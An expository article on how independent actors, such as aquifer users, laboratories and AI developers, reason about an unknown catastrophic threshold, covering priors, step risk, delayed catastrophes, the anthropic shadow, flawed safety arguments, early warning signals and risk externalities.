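# Collective risk when independent actors approach an unknown catastrophic threshold

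## What is an unknown catastrophic threshold, and when is it a shared risk?

A catastrophic threshold is a level of some shared quantity beyond which a catastrophe follows for everyone who depends on it. Carbon in the air and nutrients in a lake are familiar candidates. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, adds debris in low orbit and fish stocks. Past some volume of debris, one more collision makes further collisions much more likely, and fish stocks die out below a minimum population. Usually nobody knows the threshold in advance, and several parties push towards it because each gains by doing so. How far they will go and how far they should go are questions for decision theory (one actor's choices under uncertainty) and game theory (the choices of several actors whose results depend on one another).

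### Diekert's aquifer

*Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) uses the example of several users who pump fresh water from the same reservoir. Rain or snowmelt refills it every year, so ordinary use does no lasting harm. But if the water table drops too low, salt water may flow in and spoil the supply for all of them, and the geology is too complex for anyone to say how low is too low. The users know only that the salt has stayed out at the amount they pump now, and they have to decide whether to pump more and, if so, how much.

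Real aquifers face this danger. Fresh groundwater flowing towards the coast holds the sea back, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *The Process of Saltwater Intrusion*, and heavy pumping lets seawater move inland. *Intensively exploited Mediterranean aquifers*, a study of the Nile Delta, the Israeli coast and Akrotiri in Cyprus, identifies two limits. At the first, seawater reaches the important wells. The second is a tipping point at which seawater fills the aquifer as far inland as the groundwater divide, the line from which groundwater drains in opposite directions.

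Diekert's reservoir example supplies most of the vocabulary. Diekert measures total yearly use rather than depth, so the threshold is the largest total that keeps the salt out. The frontier is the largest total that the users have tried so far. *Threatening Thresholds?* (Diekert 2015), the working paper behind the article, calls it the "consumption frontier". Because the reservoir refills and the threshold doesn't move, any use up to the frontier is permanently safe. Beyond the frontier, the users have only a prior, meaning the probabilities they assign to the threshold's possible locations before they take the next step. Diekert compares this to inflating a balloon. Someone who has seen many balloons burst has a good idea which size is safe, but still can't say when a particular balloon will burst.

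The hazard is the chance that the next small step brings the catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. If F(x) stands for the prior probability that the threshold lies at or below x, then a step of size d from a frontier s carries the risk

[F(s + d) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

The numerator is the probability that the threshold lies in the stretch the users are about to enter. Dividing by the denominator excludes the locations they have already passed without harm.

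Diekert's model also relies on two further assumptions. The first is that the damage is irreversible, so once the salt is in, the users never get their fresh water back. The second is that the damage is "disastrous" in a technical sense: overshooting by a little does exactly as much damage as overshooting by a lot. Neither assumption holds everywhere. In *The Economics of Tipping Points*, a review of the economic models, Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024) distinguish irreversible shifts from hysteresis, where a shift can be reversed but reversing it takes a larger change than the one that caused it. For a lake with hysteresis to clear, pollution has to fall below the level at which the water turned murky. Unlike Diekert's users, actors who face a reversible shift can learn from a mistake.

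### What exactly nobody knows

"We don't know how dangerous this is" can mean at least three things.

"Unknown" can mean that nobody knows whether a threshold exists, or whether it is within reach. Diekert allows for the possibility that the threshold may lie above the reservoir's yearly capacity, in which case the users could take everything every year without ever reaching the salt. Li and colleagues describe a climate model by Gerlagh and Liski in which the world has either a constant hazard or none, and a long period without a catastrophe makes the hazard-free state seem more likely.

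Actors may instead be sure that a threshold exists but not know where it is. This is threshold uncertainty, the main subject here. Diekert keeps the problem tractable by assuming that all users share the same prior. Actors who cannot assign probabilities to the possible locations face ambiguity, which is a harder condition and may lead to different behaviour.

Finally, actors may know where the threshold is but not how much damage crossing it would cause. Barrett models countries deciding how far to cut emissions and finds that uncertainty about the damage doesn't change the prospects of a treaty, while uncertainty about the location normally ruins them. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found the same in experiments. A driver who knows where a cliff edge is will stop short of it whether the drop is fifty metres or a hundred, but knowing the exact drop helps much less when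 fog hides the edge.

### How separate actions combine

A threshold is a shared risk when the actions of several parties affect whether the catastrophe happens and all of them suffer if it does. This definition doesn't specify how the separate actions combine, and the models differ on this more than one would expect from their shared vocabulary.

In the aquifer, the salt responds to total pumping, regardless of who pumps. In Barrett's climate model, catastrophe likewise strikes every country if their combined emissions cuts fall short of a critical total. In both cases, restraint by any one party helps, but extra pumping or emissions by another can undo that benefit.

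With a technology, the danger may depend only on the most advanced actor. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms developing AI, where danger depends only on the frontier, defined as the higher of the two firms' capabilities. For example, one actor could be at level 3 and another at level 5, with a threshold at 7. If the sum of their levels counts, they are at 8 and have already crossed the threshold. If only the higher level counts, they are at 5, and the laggard can climb from 3 to 5 without adding any danger. However, the leader's restraint no longer limits the danger once the laggard overtakes it.

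Elsewhere each actor runs a gamble of its own. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, look at laboratories that alter bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between mammals. US records for 2004 to 2010 showed four undetected or unreported infections of laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year. Klotz and Sylvester think this too low, since the total includes types of laboratory that contributed no cases. If p is the yearly chance of an escape from one laboratory, the chance of at least one escape from N laboratories in Y years is

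1 − (1 − p)^(N×Y).

For ten laboratories over ten years this gives 18%. An escape would not necessarily cause a pandemic; Klotz and Sylvester estimate a 1% to 30% chance that one infected worker starts one. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also notes that small risks add up over sites and years. It counts 51 laboratories operating at the highest biosafety level in 2023, with thousands more one level below.

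The laboratories have no shared threshold, even though a catastrophe at any one of them would affect everyone. Closing one of the ten lowers the ten-year risk from about 18% to 16.5% but does not change the risk from the other nine. A year without an accident at one laboratory is also little evidence that another is safe, whereas in the aquifer a safe year at a new level of pumping shows every user that the level is safe.

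Using the wrong rule can produce large errors. Suppose ten firms agree that there is a 20% chance that a technology turns catastrophic somewhere below level 5, and all ten advance to level 5. If only the furthest actor's level matters, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the same as if one firm had gone alone, because all ten face the same threshold. Treating the firms as ten independent gambles would give 89%. The rule also determines whose restraint reduces the risk and whether having more actors is itself a danger, so a result proved for aquifers may not apply to laboratories or AI firms.

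### Sharp or smooth, fixed or moving

Diekert's salt arrives all at once. In a real coastal aquifer, according to the USGS, the boundary is a diffuse zone in which fresh and salt water mix. Li and colleagues show how one formula covers both cases. Let x be the level of pollution, say, and z the threshold. The share of the eventual change that has set in by level x is then

x^α / (z^α + x^α),

where α sets the sharpness. At the threshold itself the share is always one half. Halfway to the threshold it is 20% if α is 2, about 3% if α is 5, and about one in a million if α is 20. With a low α the actors get plenty of notice, and with a very high one they get practically none.

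Uncertainty blurs this distinction. Suppose a sharp threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and crossing it causes a loss of 1,000. Seen from the start, each additional unit adds 10 to the expected loss, so the expected loss rises steadily even though the actual loss would come all at once. *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012), a Pannell Discussions blog post about environmental management, concludes that thresholds should therefore influence decisions less than they tend to, and that more measured action may be reasonable. That seems fair for one manager weighing average losses. Several actors, however, are worse off under this uncertainty because they lose a known point at which they might all have agreed to stop. Barrett attributes the failure of coordination to the loss of that point.

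The threshold can also move. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold represents things such as the state of research on controlling AI or the readiness of institutions. It rises at a steady rate whatever the firms do, so they can wait for safety to improve but cannot speed it up. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment. The rate of disaster stays the same or rises as the gap widens, and it may jump when the frontier crosses the threshold or climb gradually from zero. "Threshold" therefore has a slightly different meaning here, because the firms know where it is but not when a disaster will come, and crossing it makes a disaster possible but not certain.

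Stopping therefore has a different value in the two models. In the aquifer, users who stop expanding are safe from that day on. A firm that stops above Fudenberg and Koh's threshold remains in danger until safety catches up. If it is 4 units above and safety gains half a unit a year, that takes eight years; at a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of disaster during the pause is nearly 8%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the general distinction using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms, state risk and step risk. State risk builds up for as long as one remains in a vulnerable condition, such as being exposed to asteroid strikes or being above the safety threshold. Step risk comes with a single event, such as pumping past the aquifer's frontier or creating the first AI far more capable than people.

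A threshold can also shift at random. Li and colleagues distinguish this from a fixed but unknown threshold because no level is then entirely safe. A level that did no harm last year may trigger the catastrophe this year if outside conditions are worse. Many earlier models of resource use similarly assume a hazard per unit of time. Diekert objects that these models make the catastrophe inevitable in the long run, even for users who stop extracting altogether, and considers a threshold that actors can avoid by going no further more realistic. This argument is persuasive for an aquifer. Fudenberg and Koh's model also has a hazard per unit of time, but the objection mostly doesn't apply to it because the hazard drops to zero once safety has caught up.

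### Two games

Whether actors stop short of a threshold depends on what each expects the others to do. Two small games are enough to explain most of this. Both use the concept of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two users, A and B, share a reservoir that yields 12 units a year, and for now they know that salt will enter if they pump more than 8 in total. Each can hold, taking 4 units a year for as long as the fresh water lasts, or drain, taking everything the other leaves, with nothing left afterwards. If both drain, they split the 12 units. Water next year is worth 0.6 times as much as water now (a steep discount, which keeps the numbers small), so 4 units every year are worth 4 + 2.4 + 1.44 and so on, or 10 in total. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

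| Threshold at 8 | B holds | B drains |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10, 10 | 4, 8 |
| **A drains** | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B holds, A gets 10 by holding and 8 by draining. If B drains, A gets 4 by holding and 6 by draining. This is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, one where both users hold and one where both drain. A user who expects the other to hold has no temptation to drain, so cooperation depends on each being confident that the other will hold.

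If the threshold is lowered to 6 and nothing else changes, holding brings 3 units a year, worth 7.5 in total, while a user who drains alone gets 9.

| Threshold at 6 | B holds | B drains |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 7.5, 7.5 | 3, 9 |
| **A drains** | 9, 3 | 6, 6 |

Draining is now the better choice whatever B does, by 9 to 7.5 if B holds and by 6 to 3 if B drains. Both users therefore drain and end up with 6 each, although both would have had 7.5 by holding. This is a prisoners' dilemma, and confidence in the other user does not solve it, because a user who is certain that the other will hold still does better by draining. With these numbers, the type of game changes at a threshold a little under 7.

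The same division appears with many actors. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes a coordination problem in which a large emitter, confident that enough others will cut their emissions, gains by cutting too because its own cuts help prevent the catastrophe. In Barrett's model, countries face a coordination problem when avoiding the catastrophe is worth far more than it costs, and a prisoners' dilemma when the margin is smaller. Both tables, though, assume that the users know the threshold at which salt enters the fresh water. If they do not, every payoff that depends on the fresh water lasting becomes an average over the possible thresholds, which they cannot calculate without a prior.

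## How likely is the next step to cross the threshold, and what does survival so far show?

How risky the next step is depends on the prior and on how much of it the actors have already ruled out. As in the aquifer, a step of size d from a safe level s carries the risk

[F(s + d) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

Diekert also writes this using L(x) = 1 − F(x), the probability that the threshold lies beyond x. The chance of surviving the step is then L(s + d) / L(s), which is easier to work with.

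### One step under three priors

Suppose the actors are at level 50 and are considering a move to 60. If no catastrophe occurs, they will later be at 80 and considering a move to 90.

With a uniform prior, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. A step of 10 covers a fifth of the remaining range at level 50 and half of it at level 80, so the chances of surviving are 4/5 and 1/2. With an exponential prior whose mean is 50, L(x) is e^(−x/50), so the chance of surviving a step of 10 is e^(−0.2) from any level. The last prior is heavy-tailed, which means it gives considerable probability to very distant thresholds. Here L(x) is 10/x for every level above 10, so the chances of surviving steps of 10 from levels 50 and 80 are 50/60 and 80/90.

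| Prior | Risk from 50 to 60 | Risk from 80 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 100 | 20% | 50% |
| Exponential, mean 50 | 18% | 18% |
| Heavy-tailed, L(x) = 10/x | 17% | 11% |

The choice of prior hardly matters at level 50, but at level 80 it changes the estimated risk of the next step by a factor of more than four, even though the actors have had the same experience. Having come this far without harm is therefore a reason for more caution, less caution or no change, depending on what the actors believed at the start.

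The choice between these priors should depend on what is known about the system. A uniform prior suits a threshold with a known upper bound. In a climate model by Lemoine and Traeger, which Li and colleagues review, the critical temperature lies somewhere below such a bound, each further rise is riskier than the last, and the best carbon tax grows faster than the economy. An exponential prior suits danger spread evenly at a known density. If the density is unknown, every safe stretch is some evidence that danger is sparse, so the hazard falls as the actors advance.

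The model by Gerlagh and Liski, in which the world has either a constant yearly hazard λ or none, applies the same reasoning to time. If μ is the initial probability that the hazard exists, then after t quiet years it has dropped to

μ(1 − λ)^t / [(1 − μ) + μ(1 − λ)^t].

If there is initially a 50% chance that a catastrophe hazard of 2% a year exists, a century without catastrophe lowers that chance to about 12%, and the risk for the coming year from 1% to about 0.2%. The best carbon tax in this model grows more slowly than the economy, whereas in Lemoine and Traeger's result it grows faster.

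However, the next step can become riskier even as actors grow more confident that no threshold exists. Suppose there is a 50% chance that there is no threshold and a 50% chance that it lies between 0 and 100, with every location equally likely. Actors who reach 50 safely can be 67% confident that there is no threshold, and those who reach 80 can be 83% confident. But the risk of taking a further step of 10 rises from 6.7% at 50 to 8.3% at 80, because the threshold, if it exists, must now lie within the next 20 units rather than the next 50. Someone who cites the growing confidence and someone who cites the growing risk may therefore both be reasoning correctly.

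Diekert assumes that the hazard never falls as the frontier advances, which rules out the heavy-tailed prior. This assumption is natural for a reservoir of known size. It matters more in other settings because, if the hazard does fall, actors may find each new step easier to justify than the last.

### Standing still and taking small steps

The aquifer's users stay safe if they go no further, because their threshold does not move. If each period instead carries a fresh risk, like a throw of a die, staying at the same level does not remove the danger. At a 10% chance of catastrophe per throw, the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty throws is 88%, and surviving the first nineteen does not make the twentieth any safer. Thirty years without catastrophe at one level can therefore prove that the level is permanently safe in the first system but be only luck in the second.

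The level of a real resource often depends on chance as well as extraction. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) models a reserve that fluctuates randomly while a manager extracts from it. As long as the reserve stays above its historic low, the manager runs no risk of crossing the threshold and learns nothing about where it is. Both the risk and the learning resume when the reserve reaches a new low, which a drought can cause even if extraction does not increase. In some cases, the best policy at a record low is to let the reserve recover to a certain level before extracting again. The manager needs this margin because the reserve can fall even when extraction is steady.

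People often hope that caution about the size of each step will reduce the danger. With a fixed threshold and no other source of information, it doesn't. Under the uniform prior, going from 50 to 70 in one step carries a risk of 20/50, or 40%. In two steps the risks are 20% and then 25%, and the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.75, again 60%. The intermediate level always cancels:

[L(60) / L(50)] × [L(70) / L(60)] = L(70) / L(50).

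Diekert concludes that a user who is going to expand at all should do so at once and then stop for good. Going slowly only delays the benefit, because the user learns nothing along the way except that nothing has happened yet, which the original plan could already allow for. This result depends on Diekert's assumption that the size of an overshoot doesn't matter. If the damage grows strongly enough with the overshoot, several smaller steps can be better, because they reduce the overshoot, although the total chance of crossing stays the same.

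### When the catastrophe comes late

The discussion so far has assumed that crossing the threshold brings the catastrophe immediately. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) separates the two events. In its analogy of a skater on thin ice, the first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the skater falls in only when the ice breaks, perhaps some time later. In the model, nobody observes the trigger. The main example is the Greenland ice sheet, where warming could already have set off accelerated melting that will take a long time to show.

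They call the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet occurred, the legacy of the past. For a single step it is simple to calculate. Let r be the chance that the step crossed the threshold, and suppose that a triggered catastrophe arrives with a constant probability λ per year. After t quiet years the legacy is

r·e^(−λt) / [1 − r + r·e^(−λt)].

Under the uniform prior, the step from 50 to 60 has a 20% chance (r) of crossing the threshold. If the catastrophe follows a crossing after an average delay of 20 years, the legacy, meaning the chance that the threshold has already been crossed, is still 19% after one quiet year. It falls to 13% after ten quiet years, 8% after twenty, and close to 1% after sixty. With a delay, even actors who stand still face a yearly risk of λ times the legacy, which is about 1% at first and falls with each quiet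 year.

After a fast advance, survival is almost no evidence that the threshold is still ahead. If the actors go from 50 to 90 in four steps, one a year, the chance that they have crossed the threshold by the end is 80%. But if catastrophe follows a crossing by 20 years on average, there is a 94% chance that nothing will have gone wrong by the time they reach 90. If nothing has, the probability that they have crossed the threshold and a catastrophe is coming is still 79%. Liski and Salanié make the same point about greenhouse gases, where a rapid recent increase leaves a larger legacy than an equal increase long ago.

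What a planner should do about a large legacy is less obvious than it looks. Let D be the damage at the current level, D′ the extra damage from being one unit further along when the catastrophe strikes, h the hazard per unit of advance, π the legacy and δ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. If advancing is worthwhile at first and the planner eventually stops, then at the stopping point the benefit of a little more equals

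[λ / (λ + δ)] × [(1 − π)·h·D + π·D′].

The term with h·D represents the planner's fear of triggering a catastrophe, and the term with D′ represents the fear of worsening one that is already coming. If retreating would do little to limit the damage, D′ is small, and a large legacy makes the planner bolder because it is better to enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this response fatalism. If retreating would help a great deal, the planner may first pull back, then advance again after enough time has passed without a catastrophe. Fatalism is consistent for a planner who is right about D′, but anyone who wants to continue has a motive to believe that retreating is useless.

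Some delays come before the threshold is crossed. In a model by Crépin and Nævdal, described by Li and colleagues, pollution x gradually builds up stress s in the system. The stress changes at the rate αx − γs, and the threshold applies to the stress. If pollution is held constant, the stress climbs towards αx/γ and may cross the threshold. Actors can still prevent the catastrophe if they cut pollution soon enough.

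### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

A clean record is also hard to trust because nobody could look back on a catastrophe that killed all observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates based on past frequencies are therefore too low for the most destructive events, such as supervolcano eruptions and large asteroid impacts.

Their simplest example can be illustrated with a thousand planets. Each planet has a 50% chance of an enormous eruption in a given period, and its population has a 10% chance of surviving one. Five hundred planets have no eruption, and people survive on fifty of the other five hundred. Geologists therefore find traces of an eruption on only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in eleven. The true chance is one in two, 5.5 times as high. The gap widens as survival becomes less likely. Ćirković and colleagues conclude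 that historical estimates deserve no confidence at all for events that nobody could survive.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The geologists know how many eruptions have occurred, but they also know that life on their planet has lasted so long, which strongly favours a low rate. Suppose they are deciding between an eruption chance of 1/2 per period and one of 1/11, and they find one eruption in eleven periods. Among planets that have survived, this record is about four times as likely if the chance is 1/2. But a planet is about 280 times as likely to survive eleven periods if the chance is 1/11. The combined evidence favours the lower chance by roughly 72 to 1, just as it would for someone who saw one head in eleven tosses of a biased coin.

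The dispute is about whether observers may count their own survival as evidence, given that they could not have observed anything else. A familiar comparison suggests that they may not, because someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has a wide mesh. If its maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh is evidence that there are no small ones. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's record and whose existence never depended on the Earth's survival. The Martian can clearly treat that survival as evidence of a low rate of catastrophe, and an Earthling with the same information has no good reason to reach a different estimate.

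Thomas's argument seems stronger, at least where the record is long. Some philosophers would dispute the step from Martian to Earthling because they think learning who one is can change the relative odds of worlds with many inhabitants and worlds with few. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also finds that the naive estimate is probably fine, though it acknowledges that its writer may have missed something. If the naive estimate is fine, no one should multiply a historical estimate by 5.5. *A Pin and a Balloon* applies the anthropic shadow to thresholds, arguing that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human push, for instance towards runaway warming, could set it off. If the case for the anthropic shadow is weak, that conclusion loses much of its support.

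If the threshold is fixed and crossing it causes harm without delay, the anthropic shadow cannot make a level dangerous once actors have reached it safely. Actors at 50 know that the threshold is not at 40, even if crossing it would have killed them. The dispute over the shadow can only affect what they infer about levels they have not yet reached, such as whether a long safe stretch is evidence that danger is rare.

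### When the calculation itself is wrong

A calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the condition that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

A safety study estimates P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this estimate is one in a billion, one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. The assumed flaw rate is not overly pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would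 be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They advise checking the background theory, the model and the arithmetic separately, because any one of them can be wrong even when the others are right.

Standing still is perfectly safe only if the threshold is fixed and crossing it has an immediate effect. If there is a 5% chance that the effect is delayed, and in that case a 10% chance that a catastrophe is already under way, standing still carries a 0.5% risk. A correction of this size hardly matters for a step that already carries a 20% risk.

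Physicists faced a problem of this kind in 1942, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb might start fusion between nitrogen nuclei in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this was not a realistic danger. The best-known written analysis, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, a year after the first test. By its calculations, hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, so the burning would die out. The three physicists still called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

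They were right about the air, but in 1954 designers from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the underlying physics but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The largest earlier explosion, in 1952, had yielded about 10 megatons, so the designers expected to stay well inside the frontier but exceeded it by almost half. Their mistake concerned d in the step formula, which shows that actors can misjudge the length of a step as well as the location of the threshold.

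Particle colliders have raised similar fears that a collision might create a black hole, a lump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter on contact, or a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that spreads at the speed of light. The standard reply, which Hut and Rees first gave in 1983, is that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the Moon for billions of years at energies far above those of any collider, and both still exist.

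Cosmic rays are an imperfect comparison for a collider, because what a cosmic ray produces flies on at great speed, while two beams that meet head-on can leave something slow enough to stay and do harm. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State addressed this difference by tracing strange matter from collisions in open space into newly forming stars. It put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. According to Ord and colleagues, the argument takes around thirty steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument is unsound, far higher than the calculated risk.

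Ćirković and colleagues object that the survival of the Earth and the Moon is not evidence that the collider is safe, because nobody would be left to report their destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by using the ages of planets, and estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues count the first safety argument's failure to account for the problem as a proven flaw, which went unnoticed while the collider ran for five years. If Thomas is right, the omission was harmless and the critics were mistaken, which would be another example of careful specialists getting such an argument wrong.

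Giddings and Mangano made a layered case that black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, would not be dangerous. Several theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If it were both stable and neutral, it would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The case fails only if all three layers fail. Adding layers is the right way to reduce P(not A), and much better than making a single calculation more precise. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* reports that physicists published no figure for the risk of a black-hole disaster. It says Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^−40 at a conference, but this can only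 be P(X | A).

Ord and colleagues consider a limit of 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. To stay within it, the probability that a safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is, must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They saw no basis for so low a figure and argued that the Large Hadron Collider's safety report should not be treated as final.

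Their formula is sound, but its result here depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A flaw in the argument does not itself provide a mechanism for catastrophe. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this for dropping a pencil, where no plausible mechanism leads to disaster and not dropping it seems equally likely to cause one. Colliders fall somewhere between the pencil and Castle Bravo, but the formula cannot determine where.

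### Early warning signals

All of this assumes that the system looks the same just before the threshold as it did far from it. Some systems change as they approach it, and this early warning signal can narrow down where the threshold is before anyone crosses it.

The best-understood signal is slow recovery. Li and colleagues give a standard equation for a lake in which nutrients x flow in at a rate u, drain away at a rate δ, and also escape from the sediment once there are enough of them:

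dx/dt = u − δx + v·x^α / (z^α + x^α).

A small disturbance fades at the rate δ minus the slope of the last term. As the lake fills with nutrients, that slope rises, and the lake tips when it equals δ. With α = 2, v = z = 1 and δ = 0.6 a year, a disturbance in clean water halves in a little over a year. Halving takes just under two years at x = 0.1, about seven at 0.3, and more than a century at 0.4, with the tipping point at about 0.41. As the lake nears that point, regular measurements should show wider swings and a closer resemblance between one reading and the next.

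Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the idea on a whole lake by adding predatory fish over three years and using a neighbouring lake for comparison. They found warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing. That is encouraging, but the change may have become unavoidable before it was complete, so the time left to prevent it may have been shorter.

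A warning signal may also leave little margin. By the time the model lake takes seven years to recover, an increase of about 5% in the inflow of nutrients is enough to tip it, and an observer needs to see several recoveries to be sure that recovery is slowing. A system pushed quickly can cross the threshold before its fluctuations give any warning.

Other thresholds give no such signal. Li and colleagues also describe models in which the extra inflow switches on abruptly at a certain level. Below that level, disturbances fade at the constant rate δ, so the system recovers as fast one unit away from it as fifty units away. A large random shock can also push a stable system across a threshold without this warning. In *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) found no loss of stability in a Greenland ice core before the sudden warmings of the last ice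 age, and attributed the warmings to chance. Later analyses of the ice have disputed that conclusion.

False alarms are just as much of a problem. Swings can widen because the weather has become more variable, even though the threshold is no closer. Suppose that 5% of monitored lakes are close to tipping, and that a test detects 80% of these but also gives an alarm for 10% of the others. Then only about 30% of its alarms are genuine. Judging such tests by known collapses makes them seem better than they are. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that had collapsed purely by chance and found that the usual indicators often rose beforehand, because selecting the collapses also selects the unusual drifts before them.

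Taking smaller steps can reduce the risk when there is a warning signal, even an imperfect one. Under the earlier uniform prior, a planned move from 50 to 60 has a 20% risk of crossing the threshold. In this example, a signal appears within 5 units of the threshold, and observers detect it 80% of the time, with no false alarms. Actors who check once at 50 and then move the whole distance reduce the risk to 12%, because from 50 they cannot detect a threshold between 55 and 60. If they stop at 55 and check again, the risk falls to 4%, provided that they wait there long enough for the signal to appear.

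## Why do independent actors take risks that they would refuse as a group?

Ten actors may each be willing to take a step that all ten would vote against. Even if they agree on how dangerous the step is, this can happen because each bears only part of the loss. It can also happen when every actor cares about the whole loss but they disagree about the danger, because the most optimistic one goes ahead. These problems need different remedies. Better evidence can settle a disagreement about the danger, but it gives nobody a reason to care about other people's losses. A charge for endangering others can address the first problem, but it does not correct an actor's honest mistake about the danger.

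### Bearing a tenth of the loss

Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w ahead of the frontier, and each of N actors loses X if it is crossed. A step of one unit has a 1/w chance of crossing it. The actor who takes the step therefore expects to lose X/w, while the group expects to lose NX/w. The difference, (N − 1)X/w, is the risk externality, the expected loss that falls on the others. A self-interested actor steps if it gains more than X/w, but the group should accept the step only if the gain exceeds NX/w.

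With ten actors, a loss of 100 each and a range of 50, one step has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe, so the expected loss is 2 for each actor and 20 for the group. Each actor will therefore step for any gain above 2, while the group should refuse any gain below 20. If the gain is 10, an actor who steps alone comes out 8 ahead on average, but the other nine lose an average of 2 each, so the group is 10 worse off. If all ten step and their steps add up, as in the aquifer, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and each actor gains 10 but has an expected loss of 20.

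The gap widens if the actors keep going. Each safe unit makes the next one riskier, but a self-interested actor who gains a steady 10 per unit stops only when 10 units remain. Getting that far means covering 40 of the 50 units, which carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The group would not have started unless the range was more than 100 units.

Every actor in this example judges the odds correctly, so more research into the threshold's location would not by itself close the gap between individual and group decisions. A charge of 18 per step would close it, because the actor would then face the group's whole expected loss. Concern for others narrows the gap in proportion to its strength. For example, an actor that gives others' losses half the weight of its own refuses gains below 11.

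Even a 2% risk may matter, because contributions too small to notice can add up to serious harm. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, imagines a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people at lunchtime. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead of stealing a whole bowl. The villagers lose their entire lunch, although no bandit takes a noticeable amount from anyone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

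Actors who don't know where a sharp threshold lies can't tell which step will cross it, so every step carries a share of the risk. This is true even though a single step does all the damage, which seems to make the threshold different from the beans. Glover compares the situation to an election. Side effects aside, a voter who knew how everyone else would vote would have a reason to turn out only if their vote changed the result, but the reason grows stronger as the result becomes less certain.

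### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The externality can disappear if the danger depends only on how far the furthest actor has gone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms. An actor who is behind then adds no immediate risk by taking a step, but the leader adds the full risk of its step unless another actor would have gone as far anyway.

Let q be the probability that another actor would take the same step at about the same time. The leader's step then raises the chance of catastrophe by only (1 − q)/w. If q is 90%, the loss that the leader adds for the whole group falls from 20 to 2, and its own share falls from 2 to 0.2. "Someone else will do it anyway" is partly true, but the leader still risks ten times as much for the group as for itself. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), an 80,000 Hours article on choosing a career, similarly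 argues that replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks. 80,000 Hours had earlier used the argument to partly defend potentially harmful jobs, but came to think that it might have been better not to draw attention to it.

If q is 100%, the danger is the same whatever the actor does, so it doesn't affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this result for AI developers. A catastrophe harms the first and the second to deploy equally, so the two losses cancel and a higher risk deters nobody. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds instead that, among countries developing superintelligence, a frontrunner that will probably win does best by pausing if the risk is high enough. That makes sense if the likely winner is also the most likely cause of the catastrophe, because its pause then removes much of the danger.

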